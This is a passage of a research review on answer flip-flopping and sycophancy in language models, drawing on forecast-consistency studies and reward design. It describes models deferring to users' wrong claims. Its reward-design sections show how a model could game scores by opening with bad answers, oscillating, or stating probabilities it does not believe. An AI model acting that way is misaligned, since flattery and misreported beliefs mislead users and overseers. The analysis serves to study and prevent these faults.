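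Most of the changes were flip-flops. The nine models abandoned a right answer in 1,108 conversations, and in 978 of these (88%) the model later returned to it at least once. In the other 130, the model capitulated and never returned to the right answer, though 75 of these capitulations began in the last two rounds, when the model had little chance to recover. Comparing only the first and last answers would miss many of these changes. For example, Claude 4.5 abandoned 52% of its right answers at some point, but no more than 26% of its conversations ended on a wrong answer.

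A model that gives in to every objection can return to the right answer without good judgement. Once it has switched to a wrong answer, the next challenge usually disputes that answer, so the model sometimes switches back to the right one. Replaying those turns without the challenge would show how often the model corrects itself unprompted.

Li, Krishnan and Padman sort the failures into types such as self-doubt and social conformity, which together make up half of them. These labels mostly describe the challenge that came before the failure, not its cause inside the model. They also count 94 cases of "reasoning fatigue" and 94 oscillating conversations for Claude 4.5, and take the match as confirmation that oscillation reflects worse reasoning. But they define fatigue partly by oscillation, so the match isn't independent evidence.

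Eight of the nine models, all but Claude 4.5, had significantly higher Position-Weighted Consistency than GPT-4o. The nine scores ranged only from 1.675 to 1.797, although the share of abandoned answers varied elevenfold.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers estimated it from the probabilities of the words in the answer. It averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of only 4.4 points, and its correlation with correctness was 0.07. Among right answers, 9.3% of the least confident third flipped, compared with 6.2% of the most confident third. Each third had 193 questions, so the difference is about 18 flips against 12, which could easily be chance.

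### Similar pressure, different behaviour

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, published in October 2026, has the most detailed results on recent models. It ran about 760,000 tests across eleven of them. The table shows how much more often four models changed their answers to 240 moral questions under each of two kinds of challenge than in the same conversations without the challenge.

| Model | User asserts the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
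|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

The first two models would appear steady if the user only disputed their answers, and Sonnet 4.6 would appear steady if the user only asserted the opposite view. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers when the user asserted the opposite view, even on questions where its samples disagreed with each other. Insults changed the models' answers less than civil disagreement did.

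An average also hides how much a model's movement varies between questions. Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on the ten questions where its samples were most divided, and by 17.5 points on questions where all its samples agreed. But questions with full agreement were so common that they contributed about half of the total effect for the most easily moved models.

The researchers didn't treat the consensus answers to the moral questions as established truth, so they also used arithmetic problems to test whether the changes were improvements. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers. When the user contradicted them fairly confidently, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

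The written calculations help explain the difference. Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical work in 15% of its replies when it wasn't challenged and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil challenges. Of the replies that showed this work, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 made most of its changes without visibly recalculating, and 98% of its replies with no visible recalculation switched to the user's side. So Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to objections by checking its work, while Haiku 4.5 mostly deferred to the user.

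Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to keep its answer when challenged if its earlier reply showed the calculation. Challenges raised the rate at which it abandoned the answer by 4 to 6 percentage points when that reply contained a full, correct derivation, and by 17 to 32 points when it contained only the final value and verdict. A derivation containing an error also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user merely disputed it. When the researchers tested new problems, they could not confirm that correct derivations had this effect.

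Nearly all the models in this study ran with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results may not apply to the same models when they reason at length.

### Confidence after agreement and disagreement

Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options and then receives advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should rise to 90% if the adviser agrees and fall to 63% if the adviser disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with this standard in their test of city latitudes. After its first answer, the model received advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's accuracy. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities, so the results may not apply to the percentages a model states in words.

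When Gemma could not see its first answer, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes if the adviser disagreed, but only about 1.1 times as much if the adviser agreed. In the example above, multiplying the 17-point fall by 2.58 would lower confidence to about 37% and reverse the answer.

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma's first answer, and that answer was hidden from the model, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%. Random variation explains some of these changes, because Gemma also changed hidden answers when it received no advice.

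In ordinary conversation the model can see its earlier answer, which makes it less likely to change that answer. Opposing advice changed 85.0% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. On average, Gemma ended up 30 points less confident than the Bayesian standard when the answer was hidden and 9 points more confident when it was visible. So a model can overreact to criticism and still seem resistant to changing its answer, because the effect of seeing that answer more than offsets the overreaction.

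Gemma was not merely copying its earlier answer. On an easy task about even numbers, it moved away from its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, but when the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one, it moved away from the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

Agreement had little visible effect when the answer was shown, because confidence was already above 90% in most cases and had far more room to fall than to rise. Testers can measure the effect of agreement better with questions on which the model starts out unsure.

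A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence.

### Arguments instead of pressure

The same preference for their own words can make models abandon right answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues gave models an argument for a wrong option without any social pressure. In some runs, they also told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. This raised the flip rate for all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The rate for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 64.3% to 83.0%.

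The argument's length mattered much less than which model received it. Average flip rates stayed between 47% and 50% for arguments of one to ten sentences, but the rates for individual models were far apart:

| Model | Right answers abandoned after an argument for a wrong option |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% |
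| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% |

Larger models were steadier within the Qwen family, but Llama 3.3 70B flipped almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its right answers after one argument in the study by Nikeghbal and colleagues, but only 5.7% over eight challenges in the study by Li, Krishnan and Padman. Specific arguments may be more persuasive than pressure, but Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched reasoning off and used different questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the arguments.

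### When the user changes the task

Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply to each task but separated several problems that can occur before it. The table shows average accuracy for eight models.

| How the model receives the task | Average accuracy | Compared with the task spread over turns |
|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% | +36.3 points |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% | – |
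| Spread out, plus two neutral clarifications | 51.0% | −4.4 points |
| Spread out, plus a change that the user proposes and accepts | 49.9% | −5.6 points |
| Spread out, plus a change that the user proposes and rejects | 47.4% | −8.1 points |

Spreading out the task lowered accuracy about eight times as much as the neutral discussion did. An accepted change lowered it by only 1.1 points more than the neutral discussion did, and a rejected change by 3.6 points more. A tester who compared the last row with the first would attribute a 44-point loss to the user's indecision, even though most of that loss occurs when the user never wavers.

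Some of the 36-point loss may come from how the researchers split or scored the tasks. Five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and smaller open models, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks when the information arrived over several turns. Such similar results from such different models suggest a shared limit, perhaps because splitting the tasks made some of them ambiguous.

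On programming tasks, Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 88% to 58% with the neutral clarifications but stayed at 88% when the user made and accepted a change. Both versions added the same number of user messages, so much of the drop must have come from something in the clarifying questions or the model's replies to them, rather than from the longer conversation.

A proposal also lowered accuracy when it came in the same message as the whole task, by 5.7 points if the user accepted it and 7.5 if the user did not. This part of the problem is about which instruction applies and has little to do with conversation. But repetition made the problem worse, and after four rounds of proposals and rejections, accuracy was 20.8 points lower for the four models in the main comparison, compared with 8.1 points lower after four rounds of neutral clarification.

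These results contain only one scored answer per conversation, so we can't compute a revision index from them. Asking the model for a provisional answer after each message would show whether it adopted the rejected proposal and kept it, or switched back and forth.

### Whether the steadier answer is the better one

Repeating a question without challenging the model's answer has little effect. Accuracy barely changed when He and colleagues did this, and Gemma never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. If a model often changes its answer after a plain repeat, sampling noise or a flaw in the script is a more likely cause than new reasoning. Giving the same answer again is not evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as reliably as a right one.

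A single challenge lowers a model's accuracy if that accuracy starts above a break-even point, and raises it if it starts below. The formula for long-run accuracy also gives this point. It is 23% for the small Qwen model and 25% for the small Llama model, so challenging them lowers their accuracy on any test where they initially get most answers right. Challenges can also prompt useful checking, as they did with Sonnet 4.6, and a rule against changing answers would prevent this.

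A model uses evidence well if it accepts far more true claims than false ones, and measuring this requires testing both kinds of claim on the same questions. In Tran's study, Qwen2.5-7B usually adopted the correct answer when the user supplied it, but a model that accepts every claim would always do so. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested the opposite case, using only arguments for wrong options. Even a model that distinguishes true claims from false ones may revise its answers by the wrong amount, as the models in Lee and colleagues' study did.

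## What reversals cost users and whether to hold revisions back

Two series of answers can have the same Flip-Flop Index but disrupt a user's plans to very different degrees. Answers of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 have an index of 0.2, and so do answers of 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. Someone who acts whenever the probability is above 0.5 changes plans four times with the first series and never with the second. For someone whose threshold is 0.7, the reverse is true. The index covers every possible threshold, so it can't measure the disruption to a user who has just one.

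The cost also depends on whether the user can undo an action. If each change of plan costs $50, the person with the 0.5 limit pays $200 in the first series. If the action is paying a non-refundable deposit, that person pays it after the first answer in both series, and the later swings add no further cost. Someone who reads only the last answer sees 0.6 in both series.

Reversals do the most harm to users who act on every change. Smith (2015) notes that single forecasts made several days in advance often change a lot from one day to the next, which can trap users in a cycle of "sell low, buy high". Suppose the gas market follows the forecasts, so that gas costs $60 a unit when the forecast turns cold and $50 when it turns mild. An energy company that buys when the forecast turns cold and sells when it turns mild loses $10 a unit each time, whatever the weather turns out to be.

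### Acting now or waiting

The standard model of such decisions compares the cost of protection with the loss from going unprotected. If closing a school loses 2 points and keeping it open in heavy snow loses 6, the school should close when the chance of heavy snow is above 2/6, or 33%. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, object that the standard model treats the decision as a single choice and neglects the value of waiting for an updated forecast. In their model, the decision-maker plans for more accurate forecasts later. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) also extends the standard model to include waiting.

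A made-up example shows what waiting can be worth. The chance of heavy snow is 40%, and closing the school costs 2 points today or 3 points tomorrow, because of the short notice. Staying open would cost 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points on average, so under the standard model the school should close today. But suppose tomorrow's forecast has a one-in-three chance of being 90% and will otherwise be 15%. If the head waits and closes only after a forecast of 90%, the average cost is:

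1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × (0.15 × 6) = 1.6 points

Waiting is cheaper because the forecast will change a lot. Now suppose the same two forecasts are noise, so the chance of heavy snow is still 40% whichever one appears. Waiting and following tomorrow's forecast then costs:

1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × (0.4 × 6) = 2.6 points

The forecasts move by the same amount in both cases, but the movement saves the user 0.4 points in the first and wastes 0.6 in the second. A user therefore needs to know both how large the revisions are and whether they follow the evidence.

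*Information forecasting for hurricane preparation* adds that decision-makers need an estimate of how much the forecast will improve if they wait. With a language model, waiting might mean asking again later in the conversation. That is unlikely to help much unless the user has new information to give the model, since repeating a question hardly changes accuracy.

### What a changed forecast does to trust

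Reversals might also reduce users' confidence in a forecaster. Richardson cites McLay (2011), among others, on this risk. Experiments have found that forecast changes can reduce trust, but that errors usually reduce it more.

In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) asked students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. Each student saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, decided, learned the outcome and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. The penalty was 2 points for closing and 6 points for staying open in six or more inches of snow. The two forecasts either agreed or differed by an inch or two, and the Tuesday forecast was either exactly right or off by two inches.

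The table shows the results of three experiments. Effect sizes are Cohen's d, which divides the difference in average trust by a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Experiment | Participants | Loss of trust from inaccuracy (d) | Loss of trust from inconsistency (d) | Trust when the forecast changed and was right | Trust when it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
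| 2 | 162 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The third experiment is the fairest comparison, because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch limit for closing. In the first two experiments, all the errors crossed that limit but only half the changes did. Inconsistency had its largest effect in the third experiment, where the difference between the last two columns was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that people mind a change more when it affects their decision, although the three experiments also differed in other ways.

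Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency. If anything, their experiment understates the benefit of updating. They set the Tuesday forecast to be right half the time whether or not it had changed, but a real forecaster who ignored new observations would be wrong more often than one who used them.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments used only two forecasts, and a flip-flop needs at least three. They therefore measured reactions to a single revision, and repeated reversals could do more damage. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that people may tolerate changes in advice less well than changes in a forecast, and language models often give advice.

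### Realistic forecasts and stated probabilities

Burgeno and Joslyn's next experiment, reported in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (2023), had a different result. They based 130 pairs of forecasts on real ones for a snowstorm in the eastern United States. Half of the 398 students also saw the probability of six or more inches of snow.

Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. But each extra inch of difference between the two forecasts lowered those odds by about 7%, so inconsistency slightly increased trust. This result may be specific to the storm. Most of the changes were increases, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than the second forecast predicted, so people may have been responding to a trend that proved right rather than to inconsistency itself. Also, only 31% of the changes crossed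 the six-inch limit.

Giving probabilities lowered the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20% and slightly weakened the effect of errors. It also improved decisions. Without probabilities, the odds that a student would close a school were 23 times higher when closing was the better choice than when it wasn't. With probabilities, they were 44 times higher.

The probabilities may need to be reliable to have this effect. In the first of the 2020 experiments, half the students saw probabilities between 30% and 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time regardless of the number. Those probabilities made no difference to trust. Attaching a poorly calibrated percentage to a language model's answer may likewise do little for users' trust.

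### Heatwave warnings that disappeared

Australia's heatwave service shows that users or forecasters can report flip-flopping when something else is happening. The Bureau of Meteorology forecasts a severity index for 90 districts and issues a warning if a district's index is forecast to reach 1 (severe) or 3 (extreme) within the next three days. Forecasters reported that the district forecasts were flip-flopping and that warnings were often cancelled during the hottest weather.

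Loveday and Carroll (2024), in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, calculated the Flip-Flop Index for these forecasts and found that flip-flops were rare. Over four summers, they counted 829 predicted heatwaves that disappeared between the forecasts issued two days and one day ahead, and only 160 new ones that appeared. Of all the heatwaves predicted two days ahead, 42% were gone from the forecast by the day itself.

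With fixed categories, a small revision can cancel a warning, as when a district's index falls from 1.05 to 0.95. But category boundaries alone would also create new warnings, and here the changes were overwhelmingly downward. Loveday and Carroll attribute this to forecasts that were too hot at longer lead times. The likely cause is that the service used one set of temperature maps to calibrate its forecasts and another for its observations. The index uses a three-day average temperature. Two days ahead, all three days are forecasts, but one day ahead, the first day is an observation, so the index tends to drop.

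Holding back the cancellations would have made the service steadier by keeping false warnings in place. Loveday and Carroll instead corrected the bias in the earlier forecasts, using three summers of data, and tested the correction on the fourth. The correction made the forecasts more stable and improved them at every lead time from one to six days, though the gain at one day was not statistically significant.

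A language model whose first answers are overconfident would produce a similar pattern, with evidence usually lowering its confidence. The remedy is also to improve the first answers.

### The case for holding back

Forecasters have practical reasons to delay a revision. Richardson describes the dilemma when a predicted hurricane landfall jumps from the western to the eastern Gulf coast. If forecasters withdraw the western warnings and the next run jumps back, they will have to reissue them. Hurricane forecasters call repeated swings like this the windshield-wiper effect. They commonly move the official track only part of the way towards a new model run, so that they are less likely to have to move it back. Before Hurricane Laura, for example, the National Hurricane Center shifted its forecast only slightly towards Houston.

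According to Pappenberger and colleagues, the European Flood Alert System had a formal rule to issue an alert only if at least three consecutive forecasts predicted that the same stretch of river would exceed a critical flow. The rule reduced false alarms with little loss of correct alerts, but it also led to under-forecasting.

Requiring a signal to appear in three forecasts in a row can screen out false alarms. If a false signal appears in 20% of forecasts, independently each time, it will appear in three in a row only 0.8% of the time. If each forecast has an independent 80% chance of detecting a real flood, all three will detect it 51% of the time. Successive forecasts aren't independent, so the rule removes fewer false alarms than this but also misses fewer floods. With two forecasts a day, waiting for the third also delays a warning by 24 hours.

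Forecasters can also treat increases and decreases differently. Pappenberger and colleagues report a rule of thumb that forecasters may raise a warning level but not lower it until the danger has passed, so that people don't relax too early. This makes sense when a missed flood does much more harm than an unnecessary precaution. It would make less sense for a language model that had wrongly told a user to take a burdensome precaution.

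### The case for publishing the revision

The meteorologist Allan Murphy argued that a forecast should match the forecaster's own judgement. He called this match "consistency", a word also used for agreement between successive forecasts. A forecaster who avoids a reversal by publishing a forecast they don't believe keeps successive forecasts in agreement but is not consistent in Murphy's sense.

Scores can be designed to reward a forecaster for following Murphy's principle. Loveday and Carroll use one that matches the heatwave service's instruction to forecast the highest category with a more than 50% chance of being reached or exceeded. A missed severe heatwave and a false alarm each carry a 1-point penalty. If a forecaster issued a warning yesterday but now puts the chance of a severe heatwave at 45%, the expected penalty is 0.55 points for keeping the warning and 0.45 for cancelling it.

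Delaying a revision does the most harm when the new information is right. In October 2016, forecasters warned on a Wednesday that destructive winds would hit western Washington State on Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they didn't immediately downgrade the forecast. The storm shrank and stayed further offshore, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn cite this as a case where trying to preserve trust by staying consistent may have endangered it.

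Visible changes can also be useful. Pappenberger and colleagues argue that an inconsistent series of forecasts alerts forecasters to possible problems and prompts them to look for other information, while a steady series may give them false confidence. The snow experiments suggest that the public draws a similar conclusion. In the second of the 2020 experiments, when the Tuesday forecast was 4 inches, students advised closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it hadn't. Pappenberger and colleagues still call inconsistency partly a curse and would prefer a forecasting system without it.

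### When a language model keeps stating its old answer

These arguments can apply to a language model that privately favours a new answer but keeps stating the old one. A model privately favours the new answer if it assigns it a higher token probability than the old one, or gives it more often when a tester asks in a copy of the conversation. The two measures may disagree, so the evidence for a hidden change is stronger when both show it.

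The case for keeping the old answer is strongest when the model's probabilities are nearly even. If its probability for "yes" moves from 52% to 48%, changing the label gives the user little information and may lead them to change plans needlessly. Requiring a clear margin before changing the label would prevent this, much as the flood rule filtered out brief signals.

But a weather service will issue another forecast in a few hours, while a conversation may end at any time. A model that waits for confirmation before it admits a change may never tell the user. The user also can't see the model's private answer, whereas people who follow a hurricane can often compare the official track with the computer models behind it.

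The user can usually judge better than the model whether a revision justifies changing plans. Suppose the user loses 4 points for having the wrong plan and 1 point for switching. If the model now gives the new answer a 60% chance and the old one 40%, switching saves an average of (0.6 − 0.4) × 4 = 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point lost by switching, so the user should keep the old plan. If a second revision raises the new answer's chance to 90%, switching saves 3.2 points, for a net gain of 2.2. The user would miss that gain if the model didn't report the second revision. If the model reports both revisions, the user can ignore the first and act on the second.

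Murphy's principle also rules out the opposite fault, in which a model privately keeps its old answer but states the one the user prefers. The Flip-Flop Index would be zero for either fault if the stated answer never changed back. Testers can detect both faults by comparing the model's stated and private answers at each turn. This comparison is an adaptation of Murphy's principle, not a published test.

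### Stating the uncertainty earlier

Forecasters can often avoid choosing between a reversal and a delay by making the first forecast less definite. Pappenberger and colleagues illustrate this with successive forecasts for an imaginary river that disagree about whether and when it will flood. They would announce on 26 March that a flood is possible between 31 March and 4 April, and keep that warning until 28 March, when they could narrow it to 1 April. ECMWF's *Taking Account of previous ENS solutions* similarly suggests combining recent ensembles and passing on any sign of hazardous weather with a very low probability.

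The table compares this policy with two others for a made-up conversation about whether a bill will pass. The model's private probabilities are 60, 45, 55, 30, 20 and 15%, and the bill fails. The second policy changes the stated answer only after three consecutive private probabilities fall on the other side of 50%. For scoring, "yes" counts as 100% and "no" as 0%.

| Policy | Stated answers | Flip-Flop Index (points) | Average Brier score |
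|---|---|---|---|
| State the likelier answer | Yes, no, yes, no, no, no | 50 | 0.33 |
| Wait for three in a row | Yes, yes, yes, yes, yes, no | 0 | 0.83 |
| State the probability | 60, 45, 55, 30, 20, 15% | 5 | 0.17 |

Waiting produces a perfect index but the worst accuracy, because the model keeps answering "yes" after its private probability has fallen to 20%. Waiting would have scored best, at 0.17, if the bill had passed, but the model's final probability for that outcome was low. Stating the probability removes most of the swing without hiding any revision.

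A user who acts at exactly 50% would still change plans three times, but could see that the second and third answers were close to 50% and might wait before acting. It would help if the model's answer included what would change it, such as a committee vote due on Tuesday. The user could then judge whether to wait, and would be less surprised by a revision after the vote.

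## Rewarding a model for updating well

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn high rewards. If the reward includes a measure of good updating, the model will learn to do whatever raises that measure, whether or not its updating improves. A reward is honest if the model can't expect to gain by stating a probability it doesn't believe.

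### Scoring each turn

The simplest reward is the Brier score of the final answer. It is a proper score for that answer, but it ignores the earlier ones. A model could output 50% for nine turns, give its real probability on the tenth and last, and lose no reward for the first nine answers.

Averaging the Brier score over all the turns removes this loophole. If the true answer is yes, answers of 60, 70, 80 and 90% have an average score of 0.075, while 60, 90, 60 and 90% have an average of 0.085. But 60, 60, 90 and 90% also have an average of 0.085, although they never reverse. The average penalises a model for each turn it spends on a poor answer, whatever the order of the answers.

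The average score rewards honest answers as long as the model's answers don't affect what it learns later. Suppose the model is 80% sure, and the user supplies decisive evidence only if it says 50%. Saying 50% raises its expected Brier score by 0.09 at that turn, but the evidence then lowers it by 0.16 at every later turn, so the model gains by understating its confidence. Using a fixed script of user messages prevents this.

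### Paying for improvement

Another option is to pay the model at each turn for the improvement in its Brier score. If the true answer is yes and the model says 60, 90 and 60%, its scores are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.16. It earns 0.15 for the first revision and loses 0.15 for the second. Over a whole conversation, all the middle scores cancel:

(B₁ − B₂) + (B₂ − B₃) + … + (Bₙ₋₁ − Bₙ) = B₁ − Bₙ

A flip-flop is therefore neither rewarded nor penalized. The total also rewards a bad first answer. If a model's actual estimate is 60%, its expected first score is 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.60 if it reports 0%, so it can raise its expected total by 0.36 by opening with 0% and correcting that later.

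The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, a design for prediction markets, uses the same kind of payment but removes the incentive to start with a bad forecast. Each trader who changes the market's probability receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the previous one. The organiser sets the opening probability, so nobody can profit by making it worse, and a trader who acts only once does best by stating their true belief. A tester can do the same by fixing the starting probability, for example at 50%.

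In a conversation, though, one model makes every revision. If training credits each answer with the total reward for the conversation, the scores of the middle answers still cancel, and the model has no incentive to get those answers right. If training credits each answer only with its own change in score, the model does best by answering honestly at every turn, because the previous score is already fixed when it answers.

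In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) used rewards like these to train small models to play Twenty Questions. After each reply, they measured the probability the model assigned to the secret word and rewarded any rise in its logarithm. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way found 33.7% of unfamiliar words, compared with 24.4% after standard training on the outcome of whole games.

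However, Auzina and colleagues counted falls in probability as zero, because including them produced large negative rewards that swamped the reward for winning and made the training unstable. As a result, the rewards for rises and falls no longer cancel. If the probability goes from 50% to 25% and back twice, the model is rewarded for two doublings without making any progress. They don't report that their models exploited this, and the game makes it difficult, because another model answers the questions and the training penalises repeated questions and long games. A model rewarded in the same way for its own stated probabilities could exploit this much more easily, by lowering its answer and raising it again.

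### What a stability penalty does to honesty

Suppose a developer adds a penalty for movement to the Brier score:

loss = Brier score + λ × (p − previous)²

Here p is the stated probability, and λ sets the weight on stability. If the model's real belief is b, its expected Brier score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the model minimises (p − b)² + λ(p − previous)². Setting the derivative to zero gives:

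p = (b + λ × previous) / (1 + λ)

If the model's belief is 0.9, its previous answer was 0.5 and λ = 0.5, its best answer is 0.77. If no further evidence arrives, its next two answers will be 0.86 and 0.89.

This is the same formula that Godahewa and colleagues use to blend successive forecasts, with a weight of 1/3 on the previous one, so it delays justified revisions in the same way. But their forecaster still has the unblended forecast, while a user who sees 0.77 cannot tell that the model's unblended estimate is 0.9.

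Looking ahead reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the model expects one more turn and is trained on the total loss, the best answer is 0.79, because an answer that lags too far behind its belief now requires a larger revision later.

Penalising the Flip-Flop Index instead would leave one-way revisions unpenalised, but it would discourage the model from correcting a mistake. Suppose the model has reported 50% and then 90%, and new evidence returns its belief to 50%. If it now reports p, somewhere between the two, the index is 0.9 − p. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at p = 0.75, so the model does best by reporting only 15 points of a 40-point correction. A model that can predict contrary evidence also has a reason to delay moving to 90%, since waiting would avoid the penalty for coming back.

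If the penalty on revisions is large enough, a model that updates honestly scores worse than one that never updates. When an efficient model starts at 50% and revises honestly at the last turn, its average squared revision equals its average gain in accuracy. The average penalty is therefore λ times that gain, so when λ is above 1, the model scores worse than one that stays at 50%.

### A combined score for accuracy and stability

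*Beyond Accuracy* proposes a combined score for systems that repeatedly forecast several future values:

AC score = accuracy + λ × stability

Lower values are better for both parts. The accuracy part extends the continuous ranked probability score to several quantities at once. The stability part is the average divergence between successive forecasts of the same period, calculated with the formula that Richardson and colleagues apply to ensembles. Users can give more weight to forecasts at the lead times that matter most to them.

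The paper tests the score on 414 hourly series from a forecasting competition. It fits the same type of statistical model to each series twice, once by maximum likelihood, which targets the next hour, and once by minimising the AC score over the next 24 hours with λ = 0.5. For the median series, the second method reduced the variance among forecasts of the same hour by 15.8%. Its squared error was 3.9% higher one hour ahead but lower from three hours ahead onwards, by up to about 6% at nine to twelve hours.

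The stability term may not have caused these gains in accuracy. The two methods are also fitted to different lead times, and a model fitted to 24 hours would probably be more accurate at long lead times than one fitted to the next hour, even without the stability term. The paper's comparison of weights supports this. Every weighting lost accuracy at short lead times and gained it at long ones, and equal weight on all 24 hours gave the most accurate forecasts at almost every percentile of the results.

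*Beyond Accuracy* doesn't claim that the combined score is proper, and it isn't. For one yes-or-no event, the accuracy part becomes the Brier score and the divergence becomes the squared revision, so the AC score reduces to the penalised loss above. With the paper's λ of 0.5, a forecaster whose belief moves from 50% to 90% gets the best expected score by reporting 77%. This matters less for the statistical models in the test, which have a few fixed coefficients and can't shade individual forecasts, than for a language model, which can learn to do so.

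The paper acknowledges that its score penalises justified and unnecessary revisions equally. It suggests that a later version could find the least movement needed for the same accuracy and penalise only any movement beyond that.

### Training models to correct themselves

Several studies have trained models to revise their answers well, mostly by rewarding correct answers instead of steadiness. The best-known early example, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), gave Gemini models two attempts at each problem. Before the second attempt, a message told the model that there might be an error in its first answer, without saying whether there was one.

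Kumar and colleagues' first methods taught the models to leave their answers alone. Fine-tuning on examples that included unchanged right answers produced a model that never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts also produced a model that rarely changed its answer. They explain that, on the training problems, getting the first answer right and then repeating it gets as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

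Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage improves the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus, α × (second score − first score), which is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and negative when it spoils a right one. The table gives shares of all problems.

| Model and task | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
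|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| Same, fine-tuned with unchanged answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, trained with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, programming | 53.7% | 56.7% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Same, trained with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 3.0% | 15.2% |

In mathematics, the net effect of the second attempt improved by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. The model gained 14.4 of those points by spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 by correcting more wrong ones. In programming, most of the improvement came from corrections. An improvement in the net effect can therefore come mainly from either change in behaviour.

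The bonus also brings back the incentive to start with a bad answer. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. If α is 2, two right answers earn a total of 2, but a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. Their models don't seem to have exploited this, because first-attempt accuracy rose in mathematics and barely changed in programming. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write the code behind a chart and gives it the same bonus whenever the second attempt beats the first, however small the gain. That model's first attempts also improved during training.

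Reinforcement learning can also improve how models respond to a visible failure. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a trained model with its untrained version on 191 conversations in which a call to an outside tool had just failed, allowing each model one action per conversation. The trained model corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the untrained one 27.2%. Correcting a call after an error message is closer to good updating than making a second attempt after a vague warning, because the error message is evidence.

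### Training models to resist and accept persuasion

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) compares training on examples of resisting a wrong claim, examples of accepting a right one, and an equal mix. The researchers had two small models debate trivia questions and generated alternative replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply.

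The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first two columns give accuracy before and after the user questions the answer, and the last gives the share of false claims the model adopted in a separate test.

| Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False claims adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% | 60.8% |
| Accept only | 65.2% | 55.7% | 85.8% |
| Resist only | 43.9% | 43.5% | 15.1% |
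| Balanced | 73.2% | 73.4% | 22.7% |

The resist-only version was almost perfectly steady as measured by its drop in accuracy after the challenge, which was only 0.4 points, but it started from 43.9%, far below the untrained model. That starting accuracy is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 27.8 points, so the training seems to have badly damaged the model in at least one run but not in another.

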